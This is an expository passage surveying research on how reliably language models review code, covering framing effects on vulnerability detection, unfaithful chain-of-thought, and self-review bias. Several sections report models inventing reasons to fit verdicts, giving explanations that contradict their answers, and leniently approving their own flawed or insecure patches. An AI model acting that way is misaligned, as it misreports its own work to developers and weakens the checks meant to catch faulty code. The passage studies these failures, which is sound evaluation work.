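Reassurance can also come from text that contains no claim about a check. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) kept the code the same and changed the text around it. They attributed the code to a leading security engineer or a new junior developer, described the benefit of recognising safe code or the danger of missing a flaw, and said that an earlier automated analysis had marked the code safe or vulnerable. The table gives the results for 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions. Each number is the share of flaws found with the alarming text minus the share found with the reassuring text, in percentage points.

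| Model | Author | Benefit or danger | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 12.6 | 36.3 | 9.2 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 17.6 | 35.0 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 16.9 | 19.8 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 21.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 23.5 | 29.7 | −9.4 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4.4 | 21.5 | −9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | 13.6 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 | 19.9 | 4.3 |

Most of the numbers are positive, so reassuring text usually made models find fewer flaws. The main exceptions are GPT 5.2 and Mistral Small 3, which found fewer flaws when the prompt said an earlier analysis had marked the code vulnerable. For GPT 5.2, almost all of the difference came from that verdict lowering detection.

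The models found more flaws but didn't become better reviewers, because false alarms on patched functions rose almost exactly as much as correct detections, with a correlation of 0.965 across all models and prompts. In signal detection terms, the context mostly moved the threshold for answering "vulnerable" and had little effect on the models' ability to distinguish the two versions. A threshold shift in either direction doesn't explain Liu and Gao's results, in which false assurances moved verdicts towards their claim, while false warnings often moved verdicts away from theirs. The difference may arise because a model can compare a claim about a check with the code, but can't do the same with a claim about the author.

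Whether reassurance or warning had more effect depended on which part of the prompt changed. A sentence about the benefits of recognising safe code lowered detection by 25 points on average compared with a neutral prompt, while one about the danger of missing a flaw made almost no difference. When the task itself changed, asking models to look for violations of coding guidelines raised detection by 16 points, while asking them to verify that the code followed the guidelines lowered it by only 4.

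The author's reputation had about twice as much effect on flaws that require following values through the program, such as division by zero, as on those with an obvious signature. Missing checks can fall into either group. A check on the divisor would prevent a division by zero, and a bounds check would prevent an out-of-bounds write, which was among the flaws least affected by the author's reputation.

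A changed verdict often came with a made-up reason. GPT 5.2 called nine vulnerable functions unsafe only when the prompt attributed them to the security engineer, but it named the real flaw in just two of them. In one case, it warned of a pointer problem that didn't exist, which suggests that it wrote the explanation to fit the verdict. A model could also make up a check to justify a "safe" verdict. Shahriar and colleagues limited explanations to ten words and didn't report how often this happened.

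### From a tool's notes to the model's own words

In Liu and Gao's experiment, the assurance came from a supposed analysis tool, and the prompt described the analysis as exact for the function's own code. A model might trust its own plan or a docstring more or less than such a tool. A sentence such as "I will validate the input" could plausibly also discourage a model from looking for the check, but the study doesn't show this.

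The experiment also started with someone else's false statement, so it can help explain why a model repeats the claim that a check exists, but not why it would make the claim unprompted. A more direct test would place the same false sentence in a tool's notes, in a docstring or in the model's own earlier plan, and leave it out of a fourth version. Researchers could then count how often reviews of each version describe the missing check as present.

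## Whether line-by-line reasoning helps

If a model misses an absent check mainly because it doesn't look for one, an obvious remedy is to make it look at everything with a line-by-line review. The argument for such a review has three premises:

1. A model that must comment on every line pays attention to every line.
2. A model that pays attention to a line describes it correctly.
3. Correct descriptions lead to a correct verdict.

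Here is the earlier `withdraw` function without its check, with the kind of comments a model might write:

```python
def withdraw(account, amount):
    account.balance -= amount   # subtracts the amount from the balance
    return account.balance      # returns the new balance
```

Both comments are true, and together they cover everything the function does. Neither shows that a customer can overdraw the account, because the line that would prevent it is missing and so gets no comment. The model can describe every line this way without checking whether the function needs others.

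A comment can also be false. The model might write "subtracts the validated amount" because most functions of this kind validate the amount, or because a docstring describes that validation.

How closely a model reads a line may also depend on what it is asked to do with it. In Liu and Gao's tests, printing the cited line next to each false note didn't help deepseek-chat, but asking it in a separate call to compare the notes with the code did. Asking a model to comment on a line is probably more like printing the line than asking for a comparison, since it gives the model no particular claim to test.

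Accurate descriptions don't reliably lead to correct verdicts either. In Liu and Gao's early audits, deepseek-chat described nearby code well but still misjudged most pairs of functions. Some self-reviews state the right rule and then reach the wrong verdict.

Line-by-line comments are easier to check, whatever the review's verdict, because a developer can compare each one with its line. To check a general statement such as "the input is validated", the developer has to search the whole function for code that supports it.

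### Tracing a program and auditing it

Step-by-step reasoning helps a model predict what a program will output. In preliminary experiments, Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat 50 short Python programs from the CRUXEval benchmark. The model predicted 88% of the outputs correctly when it answered directly and 98% when it reasoned step by step. On 85 programs from another benchmark, the score rose from 89% to 100%. A model that writes down a variable's value after each step can use that value in the next one, instead of working out the whole result at once.

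The audits of 30 pairs of C and C++ functions don't show the same benefit. All of them used step-by-step reasoning, so there are no audits with direct answers to compare them with. Liu and Gao added more structure with a checklist of obligations, which are conditions that must hold for an operation to be safe. The checklist reduced the number of correctly judged pairs from 10 to 5 or 6 because the model called more functions safe.

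In another test, the model reconsidered its verdicts in light of the analyser's concerns and got 9 pairs right. It changed seven verdicts, and five of those changes turned a correct "safe" verdict on a patched function into a false alarm. Neither the checklist, which made the model more lenient, nor reconsidering, which made it stricter, improved its accuracy. With only 30 pairs, some of these differences could be due to chance.

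Missing checks might be easier to find if the model describes which states the program can be in at various points in the code, as in *HoarePrompt* (2026). For `withdraw`, the description just before the subtraction could include "the amount may be larger than the balance", which exposes the missing check in a way that a comment on the subtraction doesn't. The model still has to predict these states, so it could also wrongly write that the amount is within the balance.

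### Think and Verify

Zibaeirad and Vieira (2025), in *Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection*, reported large gains from structured reasoning. They tested ten open models, none larger than 34 billion parameters, on 593 vulnerabilities from projects such as the Linux kernel and on the patched versions of the same code. They compared four prompts:

- Baseline asks only whether the code contains a particular type of flaw.
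- Chain-of-Thought leads the model through six steps, including the code's structure, known patterns of vulnerability and the flow of data.
- Think asks the model to write its reasoning and its assessment in separate sections.
- Think & Verify adds a second pass in which the model re-examines its conclusion, states its confidence and rates the severity of the flaw.

| Prompt | Correct on vulnerable code | Correct on patched code | "Not sure" |
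|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 36.7% | 34.0% | not reported |
| Chain-of-Thought | 44.9% | 54.9% | 20.3% |
| Think | 55.5% | 51.6% | 17.3% |
| Think & Verify | 57.9% | 57.7% | 9.1% |

The gain over the baseline is probably smaller than it looks. With the baseline prompt, Qwen2.5-coder 7B recognised 0.34% of the vulnerable samples, so it must have answered "no" almost every time. A model that does this should be right about nearly all the patched code, but this one scored 49.9%. For eight of the ten models, the baseline score on patched code is within about one point of half what the model would score if it gave the same answers on both versions.

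This suggests that an error halved those scores, although Zibaeirad and Vieira describe the patch task only briefly and there could be another explanation. A small set of newer vulnerabilities doesn't show the pattern: Codellama 34B found none of the flaws with the baseline prompt and scored 100% on the patches. If the main scores are halved, the true baseline is slightly above 50%, about as good as guessing, and Think & Verify adds less than 10 points instead of more than 20.

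The verification pass may also have made the models more decisive rather than more accurate. If "not sure" answers were counted as wrong, 63% of the definite answers were correct with Chain-of-Thought and 64% with Think & Verify.

Detection also moved in opposite directions for different models, which the averages don't show. Between the baseline and Think & Verify, it rose from 0.3% to 55.3% for Qwen2.5-coder 7B and fell from 93.9% to 56.1% for DeepSeek-v2. Each model had been giving the same answer almost every time, and the longer prompt stopped that. This is a real improvement, but mostly over a very poor baseline prompt. Zibaeirad and Vieira scored only the verdicts, so their results don't show whether the reasoning described the code correctly.

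### Asking for explanations and fixes

Jin and Chen studied a simpler task, judging whether a short Python function does what its description requires. Their 2025 paper, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, tested three models on correct functions only. Their fuller 2026 study, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, used the same three benchmarks and types of prompt, and added a faulty version of each function, two open models, an analysis of the explanations and a method for overturning wrong rejections.

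The Direct prompt asks for a yes or no. Direct + Explain also asks for a short reason. The Full prompt asks for a yes or no and, if the answer is no, an explanation and corrected code.

In the 2025 paper, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct functions in HumanEval, one of its benchmarks, with the Direct prompt, 22.0% with Direct + Explain, and 11.0% with Full. The drops from Direct to Full were smaller for Gemini 2.0 Flash (59.1% to 53.0%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (78.0% to 67.0%). The tests included no faulty functions, so the results don't show whether the models became worse at judging code or just stricter.

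The 2026 study can, and the next table gives its HumanEval results for the Direct and Full prompts. The last column gives d-prime, calculated with the formula from the deletion test. A higher d-prime means the model is better at telling faulty code from correct code.

| Model | Correct code rejected | Faulty code accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% → 73.2% | 2.4% → 0% | 2.61 → undefined |
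| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% → 36.0% | 2.4% → 0.6% | 2.61 → 2.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% → 34.1% | 8.5% → 5.5% | 2.03 → 2.01 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% → 48.8% | 6.7% → 4.9% | 1.86 → 1.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% → 84.1% | 17.1% → 6.1% | 0.77 → 0.55 |

With the Full prompt, every model rejected more correct code and accepted less faulty code. Sensitivity changed little, and the changes could be noise because some depend on only a few functions. The prompt mainly made the models stricter. GPT-4o accepted four fewer faulty functions and rejected 77 more correct ones.

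The rates aren't very stable. With the Direct prompt, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct HumanEval functions in the first paper and 73.8% in the second. Jin and Chen acknowledge that small differences in wording and updates to the models can change their results.

These studies are also weaker evidence against line-by-line review than they may seem, because under all three prompts the model gives its verdict first, so any explanation it writes can't affect that verdict. The change in verdicts must come from the request for an explanation or a fix, which the model reads before it answers. The Full prompt may also lead the model to expect that something is wrong, since most of its instructions apply only if the answer is no.

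Jin and Chen's 2025 paper includes two other prompts that put the description first. In one, the model lists the obligations in the requirement, marks each as satisfied or not, and then gives a verdict. In the other, it summarises what the program should do, describes what the code does, and compares the two. GPT-4o's acceptance of correct HumanEval functions rose from 52.4% to 72.0% with the first and to 85.4% with the second. Across three models and three benchmarks, each of the two raised acceptance in seven of nine comparisons.

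Jin and Chen say these prompts direct the models' attention to the differences that matter. But they tested the prompts only on correct code, so the prompts may simply have made the models more lenient. Liu and Gao's checklist did make models more lenient, and it made their results worse.

### What the explanations got wrong

Jin and Chen classified 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. Almost half (48.2%) claimed a logic error or a missing step, often without an example to demonstrate it. Another 14.1% added a requirement that the description didn't contain, 13.2% reported a mistake at a boundary that the code handled correctly, and 11.7% misread the requirement. Some of these must be false claims that a check is missing, but the classification has no separate category for them.

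When a model correctly rejected faulty code, its explanation often named the wrong kind of fault. With GPT-4o as the judge, explanations matched the recorded type of fault in 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. Explanations were most often correct (81%) for missing logic, a category that includes missing checks.

That 81% may reflect a tendency to blame missing logic by default rather than skill at noticing absent code. In one of Jin and Chen's examples, a loop that counts the digits of a number stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model noticed the bad stopping condition but described the fault as missing logic. The 81% also leaves out the faulty functions that the models accepted, where they would be most likely to claim that absent code is present.

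Some explanations contradicted the verdicts they came with. GPT-4o gave 61 such answers, and in 93% of them it rejected code that its explanation described as correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave 147, usually accepting code while describing a defect in it. These contradictions made up only about 2% of GPT-4o's answers and 5% of Gemini's, but they are direct evidence that a model's verdict does not always follow from its explanation.

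### Testing the proposed fix

When a model rejects code and proposes a fix, it makes a prediction that software can test. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs the original code and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on additional tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement.

| Original code | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes and behaves the same | Changes the verdict to "yes" |
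| Passes | Fails | Changes the verdict to "yes" |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the verdict "no" |
| Fails | Fails | Asks the model again, up to twice, with the failed tests |

On average across the five models, the filter cut the share of correct functions rejected from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, a larger set of short Python tasks. The share of faulty functions accepted changed by less than two percentage points on both benchmarks. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, it rose from 0% to 1.8%.

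The tests probably account for most of the filter's success. The benchmark's correct solutions should pass its tests by design, so a developer who had those tests could run them without asking a model whether the code is correct. Jin and Chen don't report how well the filter works with only the tests that GPT-4o wrote, which would be closer to the situation of someone reviewing new code.

The filter also runs only after the model rejects code. If a model accepts `withdraw` because it wrongly assumes the function checks the balance, there is no fix to test, so the false claim goes uncorrected.

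### Whether the reasoning produced the answer

An explanation that contradicts the model's verdict can't be the whole reason for it, and even one that agrees may not be the reason. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. They can't tell this from the text alone, so they look for cases where the model's answers and its stated reasons are inconsistent.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. One pair was whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and the same question with the places swapped. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both. It answered the first question correctly by comparing hemispheres, but for the second it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.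 Either argument could seem plausible on its own, but together they suggest that the model was biased towards "no" and produced reasoning to justify that answer.

The researchers collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. The rate ranged from 0.04% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. These models are no longer current, and none of the questions were about code.

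Arcuschin and colleagues found signs of the lean in the models' internal states before the reasoning began. This supports the idea that the answer came first, but they don't claim to have proved it. Reversing a question might also lead the model to recall different facts, and reasoning from those facts could then have produced the answer.

More reasoning didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly less faithful when allowed up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning than when allowed 1,024. On some questions, the model declined to answer for lack of information under the lower limit but made up reasons for a yes or a no under the higher one. A prompt that requires a comment on every line could have a similar effect, because the model has to write something even where it has nothing reliable to report.

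Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), a reply to earlier studies of unfaithful reasoning. It gave models maths problems they couldn't solve on their own, along with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. Some clues were obvious, while others took several steps to work out.

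METR examined 21,272 attempts involving clues that models couldn't use without written reasoning, and found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. Another model, which read the reasoning but didn't see the clue, recognised 99.3% of the attempts that used a clue and wrongly suspected 3.8% of those that didn't. The models often didn't mention obvious clues, but the second model could usually still tell when they had used one.

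Researchers disagree about how much an omission counts against a model's reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a hint doesn't by itself make the reasoning unfaithful, because a model's internal computation may not translate neatly into a list of steps.

METR's result is encouraging for difficult reviews, such as following a value through several functions, where the model probably needs to write out its steps. It is less encouraging for a short function like `withdraw`, which a model may judge safe without any written reasoning. The comments may then not contain the real basis for the verdict.

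### Unfaithful reasons and false descriptions

A review can describe the code correctly but give reasons that did not affect its verdict, or give the real reason for its verdict but describe the code incorrectly. The table shows the four combinations for a version of `withdraw` that lacks its check.

| | The description is true | The description is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The reasoning is faithful** | The model calls the function unsafe because no line compares the amount with the balance, and writes this. | The model calls the function safe because it has taken the check to be there, and writes this. |
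| **The reasoning is unfaithful** | The model calls the function safe because a senior engineer wrote it, but cites only correct descriptions of its lines. | The model calls the function safe because a senior engineer wrote it, but cites a check that doesn't exist. |

The two problems need different tests. A reader can find a false description by comparing it with the code. Researchers test for unfaithful reasoning by changing the suspected cause, such as the author's name, and checking whether the verdict changes while the model never mentions that cause in its stated reasons. Requiring the model to cite evidence for each claim makes false descriptions easier to catch, but the model can still cite real lines of code to support a verdict it reached for another reason.

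A developer deciding whether to rely on a check needs a true description of the code more than a faithful account of the model's reasoning. Faithfulness matters when the developer corrects the model. If the model called `withdraw` safe because it inferred that the check was there, pointing out that the check is missing should change the verdict. If it based the verdict on the author's reputation, it may acknowledge the correction but give another reason for calling the function safe.

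## How reliably models grade their own code

In most of the studies so far, models reviewed code that they hadn't written. In self-review, the model that made a mistake also has to find it. The review could be too lenient because the model still has the misconception that led to the mistake, because it prefers code in its own style, or because the conversation presents the code as its own earlier work. It matters which cause is responsible, because they call for different remedies.

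### Three causes of leniency

A shared misconception is the simplest of the three. The intact version of `withdraw` refuses any amount larger than the balance, but a request to withdraw −50 passes that check, and the function then adds 50 to the account. A model that didn't think of negative amounts when writing the function may not think of them when reviewing it. A new conversation wouldn't help much, because the problem is what the model knows or thinks of, not what the conversation contains.

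Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of others when it compares or scores them. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, summarise earlier research on it. Panickssery and others found in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognise its own text, and that this ability was linked to a preference for that text. Wataoka and others traced the preference to perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. For a program of N tokens,

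perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token<sub>i</sub> | task, earlier tokens))

Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of 0.1. A model writes tokens to which it gives a high probability, so its own code usually has a low perplexity. A judge that gives higher scores to familiar text will therefore favour its own code, even when it has no information about who wrote it. Self-preference can also be harmless, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

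Self-attribution bias, mentioned earlier, concerns a single piece of code and how the conversation presents it.

| Cause of leniency | Would a fresh conversation remove it? | Would a different model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer shares the author's misconception | No | Only if the other model understands the point better |
| The reviewer prefers its own style | No, because the style is in the code | Probably, unless the two models are closely related |
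| The code appears as the reviewer's own earlier turn | Yes | Yes |

Researchers can isolate self-attribution bias by giving the same reviewer the same code and changing only where it appears in the conversation. They can isolate self-preference by comparing how a model rates its own code with how it rates equally correct code by other authors. A shared misconception is harder to isolate. If a model overlooks a mistake in its own code in a fresh conversation, researchers also have to show it the same mistake in someone else's code. If it overlooks the mistake there too, a misconception is a better explanation than self-preference.

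### A correct rule and a wrong verdict

In *Articulate but Wrong* (May 2026), models reviewed their own Python 2 conversions in a separate call, without being told that they had written them. Self-attribution bias is therefore unlikely to explain any leniency, but a shared misconception or self-preference could.

In the study, 11 models each converted 60 snippets with three different prompts, for a total of 1,980 conversions. In 20 of the snippets, a conversion could easily change the program's behaviour without causing an error. Of the 660 conversions of those snippets, 262 changed the behaviour. In 83 of these 262 cases (31.7%), the model that had made the change answered that the behaviour was the same.

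The paper labels the models M1 to M11 in its results instead of naming them. The counts here are calculated from its percentages.

| Model | Conversions that changed behaviour (of 60) | Changes the same model endorsed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| M4 | 22 | 18 | 81.8% |
| M2 | 35 | 27 | 77.1% |
| M8 | 23 | 6 | 26.1% |
| M6 | 34 | 7 | 20.6% |
| M3, M5, M7, M9, M10 and M11 | 9 to 39 each | 0 | 0% |

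Almost none of these models has a miss rate near the average of 31.7%. Three models account for 70 of the 83 misses, and six missed nothing. (The paper's text mentions five models with no misses, but only the counts in its table add up to 83.) The miss rate has little to do with how well a model converts code. M5 changed the code's behaviour most often, in 39 of 60 conversions, but rejected all 39.

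However, a 0% miss rate doesn't prove that a model reviews well, because a model that answered NO to every question would also miss nothing. The paper doesn't report how often each model rejected conversions that preserved the behaviour, so readers can't rule this out.

Most of the misses (75 of 83) involved numbers, and many of those involved division. This invented function shows the problem:

```python
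def average(total, count):
    return total / count
```

For `average(5, 2)`, the result changes from 2 to 2.5, as in the earlier example, unless the conversion replaces `/` with `//`. In one case of this kind, M1 kept `/` and then endorsed its conversion with an explanation that amounts to four statements:

1. In Python 2, `/` gives a whole number when both operands are whole.
2. In Python 3, `/` gives a decimal number.
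3. The conversion uses the same operator as the old code.
4. Therefore, the behaviour is the same.

The first three statements are true, but they imply the opposite of the fourth. If the operator stays the same but its meaning changes, the result changes too.

The paper describes the model as explaining the difference and then declaring the behaviour preserved, but in the printed answer, YES comes before the explanation. The explanation can't have produced that verdict, just as it couldn't in Jin and Chen's tests. M1 might have answered better if the prompt had asked for the reasoning first, but the study didn't test that. It also didn't test reviews that used tools or combined several votes.

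The paper prints two more of M1's reviews, and both are wrong about Python. One describes Python 2's division correctly but states that Python 3 works the same way, while the other states that division is the same in both versions. Both contradict another review in which M1 gave the correct rule. A model's misconception may not be fixed, and asking about the same rule again can produce a different answer.

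Some of the 83 endorsements may be more defensible because the oracle treated 2 and 2.0 as different results. When the researchers treated them as equal, the share of conversions that changed the behaviour fell from 39.7% to about 26.7%, so about 86 of the 262 changes affected only the type of number. The type can matter, because Python doesn't accept 2.0 as a list index, but a reviewer could reasonably consider the behaviour unchanged. The paper doesn't report how many of the endorsed changes affected only the type.

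The study didn't have the models review each other's conversions, so it can't distinguish a shared misconception from self-preference. It does suggest that a second model might make the same mistakes as the first. The models tended to fail on the same snippets, with an average correlation of 0.52 between pairs of models. On a few snippets, at least eight of the 11 models failed whichever prompt the researchers used.

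### The same patch in a different place

Khullar and colleagues (March 2026) isolated self-attribution bias by placing the same code in different parts of a conversation. In their test of correctness, GPT-5 wrote patches for issues from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source projects with tests that determine whether a patch works. GPT-5 then rated how likely each patch was to be correct on a ten-point scale. In one version, the patch appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In another, it appeared as GPT-5's own previous turn, before the user asked for a rating. In a third, GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in a single response.

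The researchers scored the ratings by AUROC, another name for the ROC-AUC used earlier, which here measures how well the ratings rank working patches above faulty ones. If the ratings for each group follow a bell curve of equal width, the AUROC can be converted to the d-prime from the deletion test:

d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

| Where the patch appears | AUROC | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|
| User's message in a new conversation | 0.99 | 3.3 |
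| GPT-5's previous turn | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| Same response as the rating | 0.89 | 1.7 |

With an AUROC of 0.99, GPT-5 rates a faulty patch above a working one in about 1 of 100 pairs. At 0.89, it does so in about 11. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so adding one point to every rating wouldn't have changed it. It fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of faulty patches more than its ratings of working ones, so a stricter approval threshold wouldn't fully correct the problem.

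The 0.99 is surprisingly high, given how badly models did on pairs of flawed and fixed functions in other studies. SWE-bench is public, so GPT-5's training data may have included some of the official fixes. The paper also gives no margin of error for the three scores. The drop from one position to another is better evidence than the scores, since any advantage from memorized fixes should apply to all three positions.

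Claude Sonnet 4 still had an AUROC of 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches presented as its own previous turn. Across other pairs of models, ratings also rose most when the author and the reviewer were the same model. The position of the code in the conversation therefore doesn't explain the whole effect. Its style doesn't either, because GPT-5 did well in the new conversation, where the style was the same. The bias seems to need both position and style, perhaps because a model can somehow recognise its own text. This makes self-preference and self-attribution bias harder to separate in practice than by definition.

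It also means that testing a self-reviewer on code it didn't write can make it look better than it is. A company that tests its reviewer on a fixed set of patches written by humans or other models might measure 0.99 and then get 0.89 when the model reviews its own work.

Telling a model who wrote the code had little effect. In a separate test, models rated the security risk of flawed patches in a new conversation. The prompt attributed the patch to the reviewer, attributed it to another model, or didn't mention an author. Each model's average ratings were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Risk ratings fell much further when the patch was in the model's own previous turn. In one setting, this bias made a model five times as likely to approve an insecure patch.

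Khullar and colleagues varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could use to reason before it rated the security risk. They found no consistent change in the bias, though it weakened in some cases. They suggest that long reasoning may make the earlier code seem less like the model's own. All of these conversations were short, so the bias could be stronger or weaker after an agent has worked on a project for hours.

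### Flaws that models find in their own code

Some results are more favourable to self-review. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) asked five models for security reviews of 89 vulnerable pieces of code that the models themselves had written. The models recognised 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable. Mistral Large recognised all 17 of its own, Llama 3.3 70B 14 of 17, Gemini 2.5 Flash 14 of 18, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13 of 19 and GPT-4o 12 of 18.

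Many of these flaws were missing checks, so the study is unusually close to the error in question. A typical example is this line of C, which reserves memory for n whole numbers:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Each number takes 4 bytes. If n is 2<sup>30</sup> + 1, the program needs 2<sup>32</sup> + 4 bytes, but a 32-bit number can't hold a value that large, so the result wraps around to 4. The program then reserves 4 bytes and may write billions of bytes past them. A check on n before the call would prevent this.

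Blain and Noiseux found such flaws with Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula. Their tool expressed the potential flaw as a formula and counted it as proven if Z3 found a value of n that made the multiplication wrap around. Such a proof is stronger evidence than a language model's opinion, but it depends on the assumptions in the formula. The formula in the example assumes 32-bit sizes, and the same multiplication wouldn't wrap around with the 64-bit sizes that most current computers use. Some of the 19 reviews that found nothing could therefore have been right if they were based on 64-bit sizes.

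The study's main weakness is that all the code the models reviewed had a flaw, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. GPT-5.2 called nearly everything vulnerable in Cichoń and Dmitruk's tests. Mistral Large's perfect score could come from excellent reviewing or from a habit of warning about everything. The paper also doesn't explain whether a review had to name the proven flaw or only had to report some vulnerability.

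Blain and Noiseux argue that the models know about these flaws but fail to use that knowledge when they write code. Their results partly support this. Telling the models to write secure code lowered the share of flawed programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%, even though the models later found most of the proven flaws they reviewed. But the same pattern could appear if the models were simply quick to report flaws. Blain and Noiseux also compare the 78.7% with a flaw rate of 55.8% from a larger set of prompts and a different Claude model. They founded the company that makes the tool they used to find the flaws, and they conclude that code needs the kind of verification it provides, so an independent replication that includes sound code would be valuable.

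### The claim that models can't correct themselves

Earlier work was more pessimistic about self-correction. In 2024, Jie Huang and others reported that language models couldn't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could make their answers worse. A survey by Kamoi and others that year found no earlier study in which feedback from a prompted model had led to successful self-correction, except on tasks exceptionally well suited to it. According to Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, the survey attributed the problem to the step in which the model has to find the error. Madaan and colleagues had already given the same explanation for their results on maths problems.

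Later work suggests that the difficulty depends partly on where the error appears. According to Song's *Cross-Context Review*, Tsui (2026) tested 14 open models without extended reasoning and found that they often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the identical error when it came from outside. The average "blind spot" was 64.5%. This finding fits the results of Khullar and colleagues. It also counts against a shared misconception as the explanation in those cases, because a model that can correct an error when someone else presents it has the necessary knowledge.

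The broad claim that models can't find their own errors is therefore too strong for code. The models in *Articulate but Wrong* rejected 179 of their 262 changes in behaviour, and those in *Broken by Default* flagged 70 of 89 flaws. But neither study asked the models to repair what they had found or reported how often they rejected sound code, and self-correction depends on both. Suppose a model reviews 100 functions, 20 of which are faulty, and rejects 15 of the faulty functions and 20 of the sound ones. It then rewrites everything it rejected. If it repairs all 15 faulty functions and breaks a quarter of the sound ones, it fixes 15 and breaks 5. If it breaks three quarters of the sound ones, it fixes 15 and breaks 15, and the number of working functions doesn't change.

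The original claim was also about correction without outside feedback, and for code such feedback is often available, because someone can run the tests.

### Review in a fresh session

If self-attribution bias were the main problem, a fresh conversation should make self-review much better. Song's *Cross-Context Review* tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model produced 10 Python programs, 10 technical documents and 10 presentation scripts, all in Korean. Five errors were then planted in each piece, and the model reviewed it three times under each of four conditions.

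| Type of review | What the reviewer sees | F1, all work | F1, code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The finished work | 28.6% | 40.7% |
| One review in the old session | The whole conversation | 27.1% | 37.0% |
| Fresh session with the original request | The request and the finished work | 23.8% | 34.1% |
| Second review in the old session | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.7% | 31.9% |

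The fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the old session (p = 0.004 after correction for several comparisons), but not significantly better than one review in the old session (p = 0.26) or a fresh session with the original request (p = 0.057). Asking the same session for a second review seems to be the worst option. The share of findings that matched a planted error fell from 26.2% in the first review to 21.0% in the second, so the extra review mostly added findings that didn't match one.

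The first version of the paper claimed that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song later found that 92% of the descriptions in one run of the old-session review appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. He couldn't confirm that they were unedited answers from the model, so he excluded that run. All three advantages would be significant if the run were included. The records of the other runs don't contain the model's raw answers either, and Song describes them as unverified.

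Language could also have affected the comparison. The reviews in the old session were in Korean, while many of those in the fresh session were in English. The software that matched findings to planted errors relied partly on Korean keywords, so it may have undercounted the errors found in the English reviews. On the other hand, the model may review better in English.

The small difference between one review in each session seems to conflict with the large effect that Khullar and colleagues found. The source of the errors may explain this. In Khullar and colleagues' study, GPT-5 rated its own patches, including mistakes it had made unintentionally. In Song's experiment, the errors were planted in separate sessions, so the reviewer had no history of making them. The bias was strongest for text that a model had just produced, so it may be weaker for an error added afterward. Planted errors also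 provide little evidence about shared misconceptions, because a model can deliberately plant an error only if it can recognize it as an error.

The overall scores are low partly because reporting a real defect that wasn't planted counts as a false alarm. But the reviews also missed most of the planted errors. A review in a fresh session found 27.1% of them, and a single review in the old session found 28.3%. The reviews found 48% and 50% of factual errors, respectively, but only 19% and 20% of missing content, so the fresh session didn't help the model notice what was missing. These figures cover documents and scripts as well as code, and Song doesn't report missing checks separately.

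### Review by a second model

Song's October 2026 study, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used the same 30 pieces of work and the same planted errors. It added reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a total of 10 conditions and 900 review sessions. The best condition, a review by GPT-5.4 that could also see the original request, had an F1 of 32.3%, which wasn't significantly higher than the 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0% with the original request and 27.0% without it, so a different model isn't automatically a better reviewer.

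The advantage of a second model was clearer when Song combined two reviews. In the first run, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 found by both. Together they found 85 (56.7%), significantly more than the 64 (42.7%) found by two fresh Claude reviews (p = 0.006 after correction). These were the highest results for both kinds of pair. Across all runs, the mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and the pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

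The gain could still come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. Song examined this by comparing the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 pieces of work with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that wasn't significant. A developer with access to the stronger reviewer may gain little by adding the weaker one.

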